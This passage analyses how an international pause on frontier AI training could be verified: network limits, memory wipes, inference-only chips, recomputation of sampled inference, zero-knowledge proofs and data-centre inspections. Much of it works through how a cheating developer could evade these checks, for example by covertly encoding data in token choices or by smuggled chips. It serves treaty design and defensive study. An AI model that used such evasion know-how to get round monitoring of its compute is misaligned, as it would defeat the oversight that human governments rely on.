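A bigger gap is that the design is meant only to prevent training models larger than the ones the pods are built to run. Lucid Computing acknowledges that it doesn't cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning inside one pod, or training models small enough to fit in a pod. At 8 bytes per weight, a pod's high-bandwidth memory has room to train a 1.7-trillion-parameter model, and its slower memory would raise the limit to 3.8 trillion. A developer with better training methods might match or exceed the best existing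 model without training a bigger one.

An even stricter limit would eventually stop helping. AI Futures Project optimistically estimates that 0.1% of the world's computing power might escape monitoring. If verifiers slowed the monitored chips by a factor of 1,000, the hidden chips would have about as much training capacity as all the monitored ones combined. Beyond that point, finding hidden chips would do more good than slowing the monitored ones further.

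### Training methods that communicate rarely

The main objection to network limits is that developers are learning to train with much less communication. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication Training) and later methods like it, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. Researchers developed these methods for legitimate reasons, such as training on computers in different places connected by ordinary internet.

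DiLoCo and its successors typically let each copy of a model train for 100 to 500 steps between exchanges. The training run for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, reduced communication between copies by a factor of about 400. Its chips reached 36% to 41% of their peak speed, about as much as in a large conventional run. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, is a larger public example, although Lucid Computing treats runs of INTELLECT-1's size as the largest. Its developers trained it with a related method, SparseLoCo, using 20 copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps, and compressed each update to 1/146 of its normal size.

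The effect on a trillion-parameter model is uncertain, but a crude calculation shows why the objection is serious. At four bytes per weight, an uncompressed update is 4 TB. Covenant-72B's rate of compression would reduce it to about 27 GB, which would take about 46 minutes to send at 10 MB per second. The thirty training steps between updates, at 10 seconds each, would take five minutes, so training would be about 10 times slower than normal, compared with 10,000 times for the conventional method. At Lucid Computing's looser limit, sending the update would take less than four minutes, so the limit alone might barely slow the run.

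Supporters of network limits reply, first, that the published runs are still far below the frontier. Covenant-72B is about one eightieth of the size that Lucid Computing estimates for Fable, and a prohibited run in a large data center would need thousands of copies, not 20. Few researchers have studied what happens to a model's quality when so many copies work apart for so long.

Evidence on quality is also limited at the scale that developers have reached. Covenant-72B reportedly performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Its developers didn't train the same model in the ordinary way for comparison, so the effect of communicating so little on its quality is unknown. The SparseLoCo paper does include such a comparison, for a model of 2 billion parameters trained as 16 copies, and reports no loss of quality. That is encouraging for the method, but the model was 500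 times smaller than a trillion-parameter one.

Lucid Computing replies that methods like DiLoCo need each group of chips to hold a complete copy of the model in training, and that a model ten times the size of Fable wouldn't fit in a pod's memory. Another method, SWARM, spreads one copy over many machines, but its developers demonstrated it with only about a billion shared parameters, and random routing is meant to obstruct it. The company admits that better compression and a differently shaped model could reduce its claimed slowdown to 140 times. With the corrected chip speed, that would be about 70 times.

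These replies are convincing for very large models but much less so for models that fit in a rack. The case for network limits also rests on published research, and companies may have better unpublished methods. A verifier could shrink the pods or slow the connections as methods improve, though each change would make inference less efficient. The parties could also restrict research on low-communication training, but such a rule would be hard to enforce because some of that research has ordinary uses and needs only small models.

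### Wiping the memory

A group of chips that seldom communicates with other groups during training must store more data, because its copy of the model accumulates changes between exchanges that exist nowhere else. If the verifier can erase a rack's memory at unpredictable times and then allow the operator to load only approved models, most of these changes are lost.

A network limit would make the erased data slow to restore. The weights, gradients and averages of a trillion-parameter model in training take up at least 8 TB. At 10 MB per second, a rack would need more than nine days to restore them, so a rack erased once a day could never finish restoring them. At Lucid Computing's limit, it would take 18 hours, which would leave six hours a day for training. That limit would also delay an honest operator, who would need 13 hours to load a permitted model of 6 TB. The rack would therefore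 need a separate fast connection to a store of approved weights, and the verifier would have to make sure that the operator couldn't add anything to the store or send anything else through the connection.

The operator also has to prove that the memory is empty. One method is to fill it with data that the rack can only produce by using the space. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each answer. If the operator has kept something else in 1% of the memory and can't recreate the missing data quickly enough, 300 questions have a 95% chance of exposing it.

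The hardware company Amodo Design has run an initial test of this method. Wiping a rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 TB unwiped, assuming the result for one storage drive applies to every drive in the rack. Drives contain spare memory that the computer can't normally reach, but an owner who rewrites a drive's internal software could use it to hide data. A hundred terabytes could hold at least six copies of the complete training state of a trillion-parameter model. On these results, a wipe doesn't yet stop an owner from saving a training run and resuming it afterwards.

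The time that wiping takes is an equally big problem. A weekly 24-hour wipe would take up a seventh of a rack's working time, and a daily one would take up all of it. Keeping the drives outside the racks would remove most of the unreachable memory, and Amodo Design's figures suggest that wiping the rest might take about 43 minutes, or 3% of the working time if done daily. Another proposal is to connect each rack to a server owned by the verifier, which would fill the memory with random data and check that the same data comes back. This might take only minutes if the connections were as fast as the backend network. But it would mean putting back some of the fast cables that the verifier had removed, and inspectors would have to guard them.

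A big advantage of wiping memory over inspecting software is that the verifier learns nothing about the owner's models or customers. But wiping memory, however fast, can't stop a site from, for instance, producing answers for a reinforcement learning run elsewhere, because the site sends out ordinary text and doesn't need to remember anything.

### Chips that can only run finished models

Network limits and memory wipes work only if someone guards the equipment for as long as the pause lasts, because the chips can still train. "The hardwired pause," whose authors include William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposes eventually replacing those chips with ones that can't.

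Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations required for training and specialize in those needed for inference. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only approved models that had passed safety standards. Restricting the operations is not simple, because training and inference mostly use the same ones. A clearer way is to fix the weights permanently in the chip. Fithian and Holliday, in an op-ed for Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen, give this as an example of a permitted design.

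Such a chip already exists for a small model. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, made by the Toronto company Taalas, which has the 8 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. Taalas claims that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, and uses about 200 watts. Independent tests have not yet confirmed these figures. The weights don't have to travel between memory and processor, so the chip needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging.

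If all permitted chips worked this way, inspectors would have reason to question any packaging plant that attached high-bandwidth memory to a new AI processor, and they wouldn't need to know what software the buyer planned to run. But some permitted chips may have changeable weights and need fast memory, and then inspectors would have to study the design to decide whether the chip could train.

This approach might not work for frontier models. With the same number of weights per chip, a model of 6 trillion parameters would need 750 chips the size of the HC1, and they would have to exchange data for every token. Gloria Z doubts that chips with fixed weights will meet the industry's needs, because they require a special manufacturing process and developers replace their models frequently. On the second point, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause would make the chips more attractive,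 since a model would stay current for years. That seems right, but companies would have to believe in the pause before they ordered the chips.

A fixed model also keeps its faults. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, an article in the Finnish electronics press, points out that nobody can correct or replace the model without making a new chip. If users discover a way to make it help with cyberattacks, the operator can filter requests but can't change the weights. The HC1 has some memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behavior. A developer could use adapters for repairs but would have to train them on other hardware, and the parties would need a rule on who may do that and how large the adapters may be.

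Chips designed mainly for inference may still be able to train. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, for instance, is meant to reduce the cost of inference, and TechInsights, in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, expects the company to keep using Nvidia hardware for training. This shows that separate inference chips make commercial sense, but not how much training a determined owner could do with a large number of them. A verifier would need to have the chips tested by people trying to make them train as fast as possible, and to confirm that the chips leaving the factory match the tested design. Gloria Z regards the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem for chips that report securely on their own software, and inference-only chips would raise the same problem.

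Another possibility is to slow down selected parts of a chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated this on an Nvidia A100 as a way to restrain AI models that behave dangerously. Reducing a shared store of fast memory to an eighth of its size made the chip up to 80% slower at reading prompts but had almost no effect on how fast it wrote replies. Training also processes large amounts of text at once, so it might slow down similarly, but the simulations covered only inference. Even an 80% reduction in speed would make training only five times slower, which is far too little for a pause.

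### Replacing the old chips

Under the hardwired plan, owners would keep using their training-capable chips until factories had made enough inference-only ones to replace them. Fithian told Nautilus that governments would meanwhile have to check that owners had set up the old chips in a way that makes training hard. The network limits and memory wipes described above are measures of this kind. He added that verification tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable.

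The transition could take up much of the pause. If it begins with 46 million H100-equivalents, the rough estimate for September 2026, and owners retire a fifth of that original number each year, 9.2 million would remain after four years. That is more than a hundred times the 79,000 that could finish the reference run in a year. For almost five years, the verifier would therefore depend on the same chip accounts and restrictions as in any other pause.

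Stopping the production of training-capable chips would still have an early benefit. In a pause that only limits networks, companies could keep adding these chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that this growth shortens the time a secret project needs to reach the frozen frontier, even if everyone complies and no model improves. If an owner with 5 million H100-equivalents tripled its stock, the 18 months in the table above would fall to six. The hardwired plan prevents this growth from the first day if inspectors can enforce the production ban.

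Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in Mint that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Holliday's figure of about ten years assumes that both the United States and China take part. Fithian finds the scale of the problem reassuring, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 support this if only China's officially attributed chips are counted. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings China's total to almost 1.8 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI used, so the comparison depends on how many chips were smuggled, which nobody has counted properly.

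The op-ed acknowledges that countries might not keep up the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. It also warns that the developers whose models go into the permitted chips could become protected monopolists. The plan would leave some training-capable chips in use in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would run declared, transparent projects. Those chips would need close supervision throughout the pause because their design would not prevent a prohibited training run.

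## Checking samples of inference work

Besides limiting cables and memory, a verifier can check the work itself. The owner records everything that goes into and out of the chips, and the verifier later picks random pieces of the record to be recomputed.

Cankaya's 2026 working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how such checks could work between two governments that don't trust each other's electronics. The equipment would fit around existing AI chips, and engineers could in principle build it from parts already on sale. The system is still a plan, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that specialists would point out its mistakes.

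### One chat request, from the cable to the check

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract. The request travels through an optical fiber to a pod, which in this design is a group of a few hundred chips with no other connection to the outside. On the way, a splitter made of fused glass copies the light into a second fiber. That fiber leads to a network tap, a very simple device that the verifier supplies. The tap receives the request and the reply, mixed with other traffic like file transfers and other customers' conversations.

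The tap divides this traffic into chunks, computes a hash of each one, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A hash is a short string computed from data. The same data always give the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. The owner stores the contract and the summary in the data center but can no longer alter them without the hashes failing to match.

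The owner may worry that the tap is leaking parts of the contract, so the owner also gets a copy of everything the tap sends and checks it by recomputing the hashes. The timing or brightness of the tap's light could still carry a hidden message. To prevent this, the owner's relay converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and forwards the hashes at random moments. The tap gets a copy of the relay's output, which shows whether the owner forwarded the hashes unchanged.

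The owner then writes a manifest, a list that matches hashes to jobs. Weeks later, the verifier draws the contract request in a random sample. The owner has to deliver the original data, the manifest entry and the technical settings of the job to a sealed room inside the data center, which contains three small computer clusters from different suppliers. The owner trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster reassembles the request, checks it against the hashes, runs the model again and compares the replies. Software then checks whether the job follows the rules, for instance whether the model is on an approved list. The room releases a result only if all three clusters agree. If they find nothing wrong, the result can be as short as the list of hashes they checked.

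An owner who can't produce data that match the hash has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different reply, the result is more ambiguous, because the owner may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room until the parties find out why. A malicious cluster could still leak a single yes-or-no signal by causing a disagreement on purpose, so the parties would need to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

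### Getting the same answer twice

AI chips don't always give the same answer to the same question, because they round numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a language model, a small rounding difference can occasionally change the next word, and the rest of the reply then differs too.

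The order of additions depends partly on the batch size, which is how many requests a chip processes together. Cankaya argues that a rerun can match exactly if the owner records the batch size, the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions and how the chips divided the work. Of these, only the batch size, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, using software that imitates the original chip's arithmetic on other hardware. The software is a proof of concept and isn't yet efficient.

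Operators could instead use software that always adds numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that this slows its training runs by 5%. A looser check accepts a reply that is statistically close to the rerun. This can reveal that a different model was used, but a cheater could still hide a message by choosing between plausible words.

That freedom matters little for a training pause, because it lets a rack send hidden data only very slowly. Suppose a rack writes 100,000 tokens a second and can choose freely between two words at one token in a hundred. It can then hide 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, a second. Sending the 1 TB gradient of a trillion-parameter model at that rate would take about 250 years. Traffic other than replies is a bigger problem, because one unexplained log file could hide far more data. Cankaya would like a rerun to account for nearly everything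 that leaves a pod, and asks engineers how feasible that is.

### What a match proves

A match proves that a particular program, given a particular input, produced the recorded output, but not that the program was doing inference. If the owner declares a training step as the program and supplies the right data, the rerun will also match, so someone still has to decide whether the program is training.

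Reading the program may not settle this, because an owner can write code that disguises its purpose. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any method that always answers such questions correctly for every program. The AI Futures Project's Plan A avoids this problem with a list of approved model weights and inference code, so the check only has to establish that the owner ran something on the list. Inspectors still have to judge the code, but only once per version instead of once per sample.

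Random sampling also covers only what is in the record. As with samples of chips, 3,000 clean results give 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the records are false. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1% of the capacity is 100 chips, which would need almost 800 years for the reference run. But this conversion from records to chips assumes that every record represents a similar amount of computing. If an owner could put a whole training run into one record, random sampling would probably never select it.

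Chips can also compute for weeks without sending anything through the cable. Cankaya proposes using the reruns to estimate how much chip time and memory the declared work should have taken, then comparing that with the pod's capacity. If the declared work accounts for only 60% of the capacity, the owner has to explain the other 40%.

### Whose computers do the rerunning

The verifier can rely on the result if its own computers rerun the work, but those computers handle the owner's model and the customers' conversations. Physical shielding might limit any hidden transmission to about a kilobit per second. At that speed, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but stealing a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Cankaya therefore wants much stricter protection for the sealed room than for the rest of the data center, and considers this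 practical because the room may need only three server racks.

Cankaya advises against trying to jointly build a computer that both sides trust, although such a computer would be simpler. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacturing by changing the distribution of impurities in the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each side brings its own electronics, and both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts such as splitters.

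The verifier doesn't need to trust every machine in its own cluster, either. A small, secure computer can send the inputs to an ordinary AI server without revealing the recorded reply, so the server can't fake a match even if someone has tampered with it.

*Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on lessons from arms control, explains that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves more doubt. Rerunning the work on the owner's computers avoids most of the exposure because the verifier sees only hashes and the size of each job. The verifier then has to work out from those whether the job could have been part of a training run.

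*notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests a simpler arrangement for parties that only want to keep a fixed model available, in which an American and a Chinese technician would set up each chip together in a data center in Greenland. That could work for a limited service, but moving millions of installed chips there would take much more work than adding taps to the buildings they are already in.

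### Compartmentalization

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a test that doesn't require reading the program. A data center passes if its work can be divided into pieces that can each be reproduced with limited computation from fixed weights and code and a small input. They argue that inference can naturally be divided this way and that frontier training can't, even with methods designed to get around the test.

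A chat request needs little new data, because the model's weights are already in place. A million tokens of text take up about 2 MB. Training on a trillion tokens uses a million times as much text, and about three times as much computing per token. A whole run passed off as one piece of work would exceed any reasonable limit. The owner could divide the run into small steps, but each step starts from weights changed by the previous steps. Those changes count as input because they aren't part of the fixed weights, and so do the running averages that training keeps.

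| Piece of work | New data it needs | Computing, relative to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Request with a million tokens | About 2 MB | 1 |
| Training on a trillion tokens, as one piece | About 2 TB | About 3 million |
| One training step on a million tokens | 10–20 TB | About 3 |

The 10–20 TB figure is an estimate for Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, and is 5 to 10 million times the size of the long request's input. A run of a trillion tokens is also small, since modern pre-training uses 30 to 100 times as many.

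A cheat who used Covenant-72B's compression to shrink the training state would still need about 27 GB for the latest update alone to a trillion-parameter model, over 13,000 times the 2 MB limit. A step late in the run also depends on the sum of all earlier updates, which compresses much less well.

Some services, such as video, would need looser limits. An hour of video at 5 megabits a second is 2.25 GB, over a thousand times the text limit. The full training state would still be at least 4,000 times too large, but an owner would have more room to use compression. The test might also miss small changes to a model. An adapter with a million extra weights takes up about 2 MB and might pass as ordinary input, so the test is better suited to stopping the training of a new frontier model than every kind of fine-tuning.

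### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof could give the verifier the same assurance without a sealed room. The owner produces a mathematical proof that a model with certain hidden weights generated a given output from a given input. The verifier can check the proof but learns nothing else about the weights, and making a valid proof of a false statement is practically impossible. The verifier's devices never handle the owner's data. Cankaya treats these proofs as a backup plan in case they come to require much less computation.

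Cryptographic proofs of inference currently take far more computation than the inference they verify. In an informal test on tiny models, proving that one output token came from a given model took over a million times as long as producing it. The overhead is smaller for larger models. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a proof system that needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. An A100 running at 40% of its top speed would process those tokens in about 0.4 seconds, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long.

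Sampling reduces the amount of proving, because the owner has to prove only the requests that the verifier picks afterwards. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips serving 17 billion requests a day with a model of that size. A hundred chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests were false. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the total. This assumes that the computation needed for a proof still grows only with the square root of the model's size, which nobody has tested at that scale.

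Proofs might be tolerable even if proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it. An owner that sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs could then prove one token in a billion, so it could falsify about a billion tokens before it should expect to be caught. Each false token could hide about 30 kilobytes of data, because the model stores that much in intermediate results for each token. A billion false tokens could therefore carry about 30 TB. That is enough for 30 gradients of 1 TB each, whereas a 90-day training run with a step every 10 seconds needs about 780,000 gradients from every rack.

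Some specialists object that a proof must also cover every earlier token in the conversation. With an average of 10,000 earlier tokens, the owner could produce only one ten-thousandth as many proofs, and a cheat could hide 10,000 times as much data, or 300,000 TB. That would still be too little for conventional training, but it would hold about 11 million updates of 27 GB, enough for 90 days of training with about 420 copies of a model that exchange updates every 30 steps. The counterargument is that the owner could publish hashes of the stored intermediate results, so that each proof would need to cover only one step. The usefulness of today's proofs depends largely on whether this works.

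Mistakes in the proof software could also defeat the method. In other applications, researchers have found proof systems with a missing condition that let someone prove a false statement undetected. Most proof systems also work with whole numbers, so they prove a close approximation of the chip's computation rather than the rounded arithmetic it actually performed.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a design that would check the actual arithmetic of training. The developer commits to a secret description of the run before it starts, then proves that the run began as described, that its steps followed the description, and that it stayed within agreed limits throughout. They estimate that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, and would slow training by less than 10%. They also list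 13 unsolved problems. The design covers pre-training of "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 and many other recent models use only some of them. No one has yet shown in practice what the title claims. If the design works, it would be most useful under an agreement that permits some training, since a pause on all training would leave no runs to certify.

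### Whether to start with inference

The AI Futures Project wants to develop inference-only verification first and verified training later. That order makes practical sense for a pause. Inference consists of many small, separate jobs, which suits sampling, and an approved model doesn't change from one job to the next. Cankaya's taps can surround a pod of a few hundred chips and record mostly text. To monitor training, they would have to surround a whole cluster or record the much heavier traffic between its racks. Inference-only checks would also let AI services keep running during a complete ban on training.

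Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that these checks are useful and that verifying training is arguably harder. Lui objects to putting all or most of the technical and political effort into them, but doesn't call for concentrating on training verification instead. The choice affects what governments can negotiate. Inference-only tools let them verify a complete stop, but if they want to allow runs below a compute threshold, medical models or safety research, they also need some way to check training.

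Reinforcement learning makes it riskier to rely only on checks of inference. Rollouts for a hidden training site are genuine inference from an approved model, so they pass both recomputation and the compartmentalization test. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists recomputation as one measure that could stop developers from smuggling out rollouts inside other traffic, but recomputation can't stop rollouts that look like an ordinary customer's requests. Even if only 0.1% of the world's computing escapes monitoring, the hidden chips (about 46,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026) would accomplish much more if monitored data centers did most of the computation for them.

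Checking inference work therefore seems right as a first step for an early pause, but not as the only step. If Peigné and colleagues are right about the 36 months, work on verifying training would have to begin well before an agreement depends on it.

### What exists in late 2026

Network taps are ordinary commercial equipment. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Amodo Design is studying how to use taps in AI data centers, including whether splitters leave enough light for the fastest links. The sealed room has a precedent in nuclear arms control, where engineers built systems that analyze a warhead's radiation and show inspectors only whether it passes. Recomputation has produced exact matches on a 4-billion-parameter model, and zero-knowledge proofs have worked on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but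 Lucid Computing estimates that Anthropic's Fable has 6 trillion.

Some important parts don't exist yet. Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, but it runs on a reprogrammable switch, and Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a version whose functions are fixed in the circuit. Cankaya also lists the mix of traffic entering and leaving an AI data center as an open question, and the cost estimate for the taps depends on it. The goal is to keep the whole system below 10% of the cost of the chips it monitors, and ideally below 1%.

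Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that researchers are working on building blocks and pilot systems. Amodo is confident that verification is possible, but it develops such tools and so has an interest in that view. Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which produced a risk assessment for the US government. He told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm confidently that China has stopped does not exist today. The two views are compatible, since engineers could still build tools that they can't install now.

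Estimates of how long that would take are mostly guesswork. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that recomputation and similar measures might take around a year to put in place. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert (David (in Somerville), 2026), concludes that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centers to turn back on.

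## Inspections and the search for undeclared data centers

Most of the equipment described in the last two sections still has to be built or tested, so an early pause would rely heavily on inspectors visiting data centers. At a declared site, they can compare what they see with a register. They also need to find undeclared sites, which means choosing a few buildings to visit from all the warehouses, factories and office blocks in a large country.

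### A routine visit to a declared site

No treaty yet sets out how to inspect an AI data center. The visit sketched below is to a site with 100,000 H100s in about 3,100 racks. It is based on nuclear inspection practice and on the registers, seals and meters described earlier.

Inspectors name the site only after they land in the country, and from that moment the owner may not move hardware in or out. On arrival, they compare the building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centers because a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster. If the halls and corridors add up to less floor space than the outer walls enclose, the unaccounted-for space has to be opened.

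The inspectors then count the hardware. One person walking past every rack, at ten seconds each, needs almost nine hours. Opening every server would take far longer, so the inspectors ask to see 300 chips drawn at random from the register, the sample size calculated earlier for a list with 1% false entries. A large diversion takes fewer draws to detect. If 10,000 of the chips have left the building, 29 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At five minutes a chip, four inspectors can check all 300 in a little over six hours. They also pick racks at random and check that the register lists every chip inside, because an owner could mix in unregistered chips. An owner with several sites might show the same chips twice, so teams should sometimes visit two or three sites on the same day.

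Another inspector traces each fiber from a random selection of racks to its other end, looking for links that the declaration leaves out. The number and photograph of each seal must match the record from the last visit. Cameras monitor the site between visits. Data centers already have security cameras, as Baker and colleagues point out, but the verifier would want its own, pointed at the racks and the loading docks.

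Checking the meters takes less time. The inspectors download the stored readings, compare them with the utility's bills, and switch on a load of known size to make sure each meter registers it.

The interviews come last. Technicians know which halls they serviced last month and who ordered replacement fans for equipment that is supposed to be off. Inspectors should choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager present. Preparing a whole night shift to lie is much harder than preparing one employee.

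### What New START's quota would mean for data centers

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots. Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice. At a missile base, they chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design but not their number. Every missile had its own identifier, and the two governments exchanged updated lists twice a year.

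A pause treaty could copy nearly all of this, with inspectors checking chips instead of missiles and owners covering whatever they consider a trade secret. The exception is the quota of 18 visits a year, which would be too low. Suppose a rival has 100 declared sites, one of which is doing the reference run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and inspectors choose a site at random for each visit. With 100,000 H100s, the run would take 9.5 months. Inspectors would make about 14 visits in that time, with a 13% chance that any of them was to the site doing the run. Visiting all 100 sites every month would take 1,200 inspections a year.

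Inspectors could instead stay at the sites. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient for known chips starts with continuing physical access. Stationing ten inspectors at each of 100 sites would take 1,000 inspectors, several times as many as the IAEA employed in 2021. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $300 million a year. If every site had 100,000 H100s, the chips would have cost $250 billion.

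### Challenge inspections

On routine visits, inspectors can only go to declared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also allows challenge inspections, which a member country can request at any location on another member's territory. The request goes to the organization that runs the convention. Its 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of the members vote, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope.

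The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, the country must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. The two sides can argue about how much of the site the team may enter, but the country has to let the team inside within 108 hours of the landing. Under a procedure called managed access, the country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms that they choose. If it withholds full access, it has to offer some other way of settling the concern.

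These deadlines add up to five days, which may be long enough to move the computers out. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which fill 56 racks of 72. The racks weigh nearly two tons each, or about 110 tons in total, and would fit on six large trucks. Recording the vehicles is therefore essential, and under a pause treaty it should start sooner, perhaps by satellite before anyone gives notice.

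An operator can delete the data on its machines without moving any hardware, but inspectors at an undeclared site may not need the data. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility is a violation, whatever it has been computing. The inspectors only have to find out whether the chips are there, which they can do with the screens covered and the computers logged off. If the owner says the building is a bank's data center, the inspectors can open a random sample of servers and read the chips' model numbers.

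No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that asks for one makes a public accusation, may reveal how it learned of the site, and looks foolish if the team finds nothing. New START avoided this because its inspections were routine and required no accusation. A pause treaty could let each side make a fixed number of visits a year to undeclared buildings without giving a reason. The limit would protect the host from harassment. The visiting side could also use a few visits on buildings it doesn't suspect, so that its choices don't reveal what its spies know.

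### When a party refuses

In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea where satellite images suggested the country was storing nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and a month later announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council, but North Korea still didn't let the inspectors into the sites.

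Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia said it would not let them resume for the time being. In January 2023 the United States declared that it could no longer certify that Russia was within its warhead limit, but did not say that Russia had exceeded it. Russia suspended the treaty the next month. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a writer who contributed to the AI Futures Project's plan, cites the treaty's expiry in 2026 as a reason not to count on an AI agreement lasting for many decades.

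A refused inspection is stronger evidence of cheating when honest parties rarely refuse. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a party is cheating, and that a cheat would refuse a visit 60% of the time and an honest party 10%. A refusal then raises the chance of cheating to 60%. If honest parties refuse 30% of the time, perhaps because they fear for their trade secrets, a refusal raises it only to 33%. This is a practical argument for managed access, since a party that can cover up its secrets has fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

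Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on a no-sale list after it seemed unwilling to allow a full inspection. On Bloomberg's figures, Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find at its sites. Computers with Nvidia chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after they reach a data center. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that during its checks Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang added that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

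Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*, the company said that on-site inspections by the US Commerce Department, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations. This doesn't contradict Huang's testimony, because a clean inspection covers only the boxes that inspectors opened.

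Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June 2025 without waiting for proof, which is reasonable for a seller, but its hardware still appears to have reached the company. The New York Times later found shipping records for more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware that reached a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia between October 2025 and February 2026, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* reports. Most of it was listed as containing Blackwell chips. If each chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, that is 16,000 chips, or about 40,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish the reference run in two years. Nvidia hasn't explained the shipments. According to the Times, about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance.

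In November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). This came about 17 months after Nvidia's block. In that time, a cheat with 100,000 H100s could have finished the reference run with seven months to spare. A treaty would need a fixed deadline for access and a consequence that follows immediately if it is missed.

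### What can reveal an undeclared site

Satellites can photograph the construction of data centers, chip factories and power lines without the country's permission. Scher and Thiergart think a verifier could set up this monitoring in less than a year. They doubt that images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and other industrial buildings may also look similar. The best clue is usually the cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. The table uses the sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten examined.

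| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

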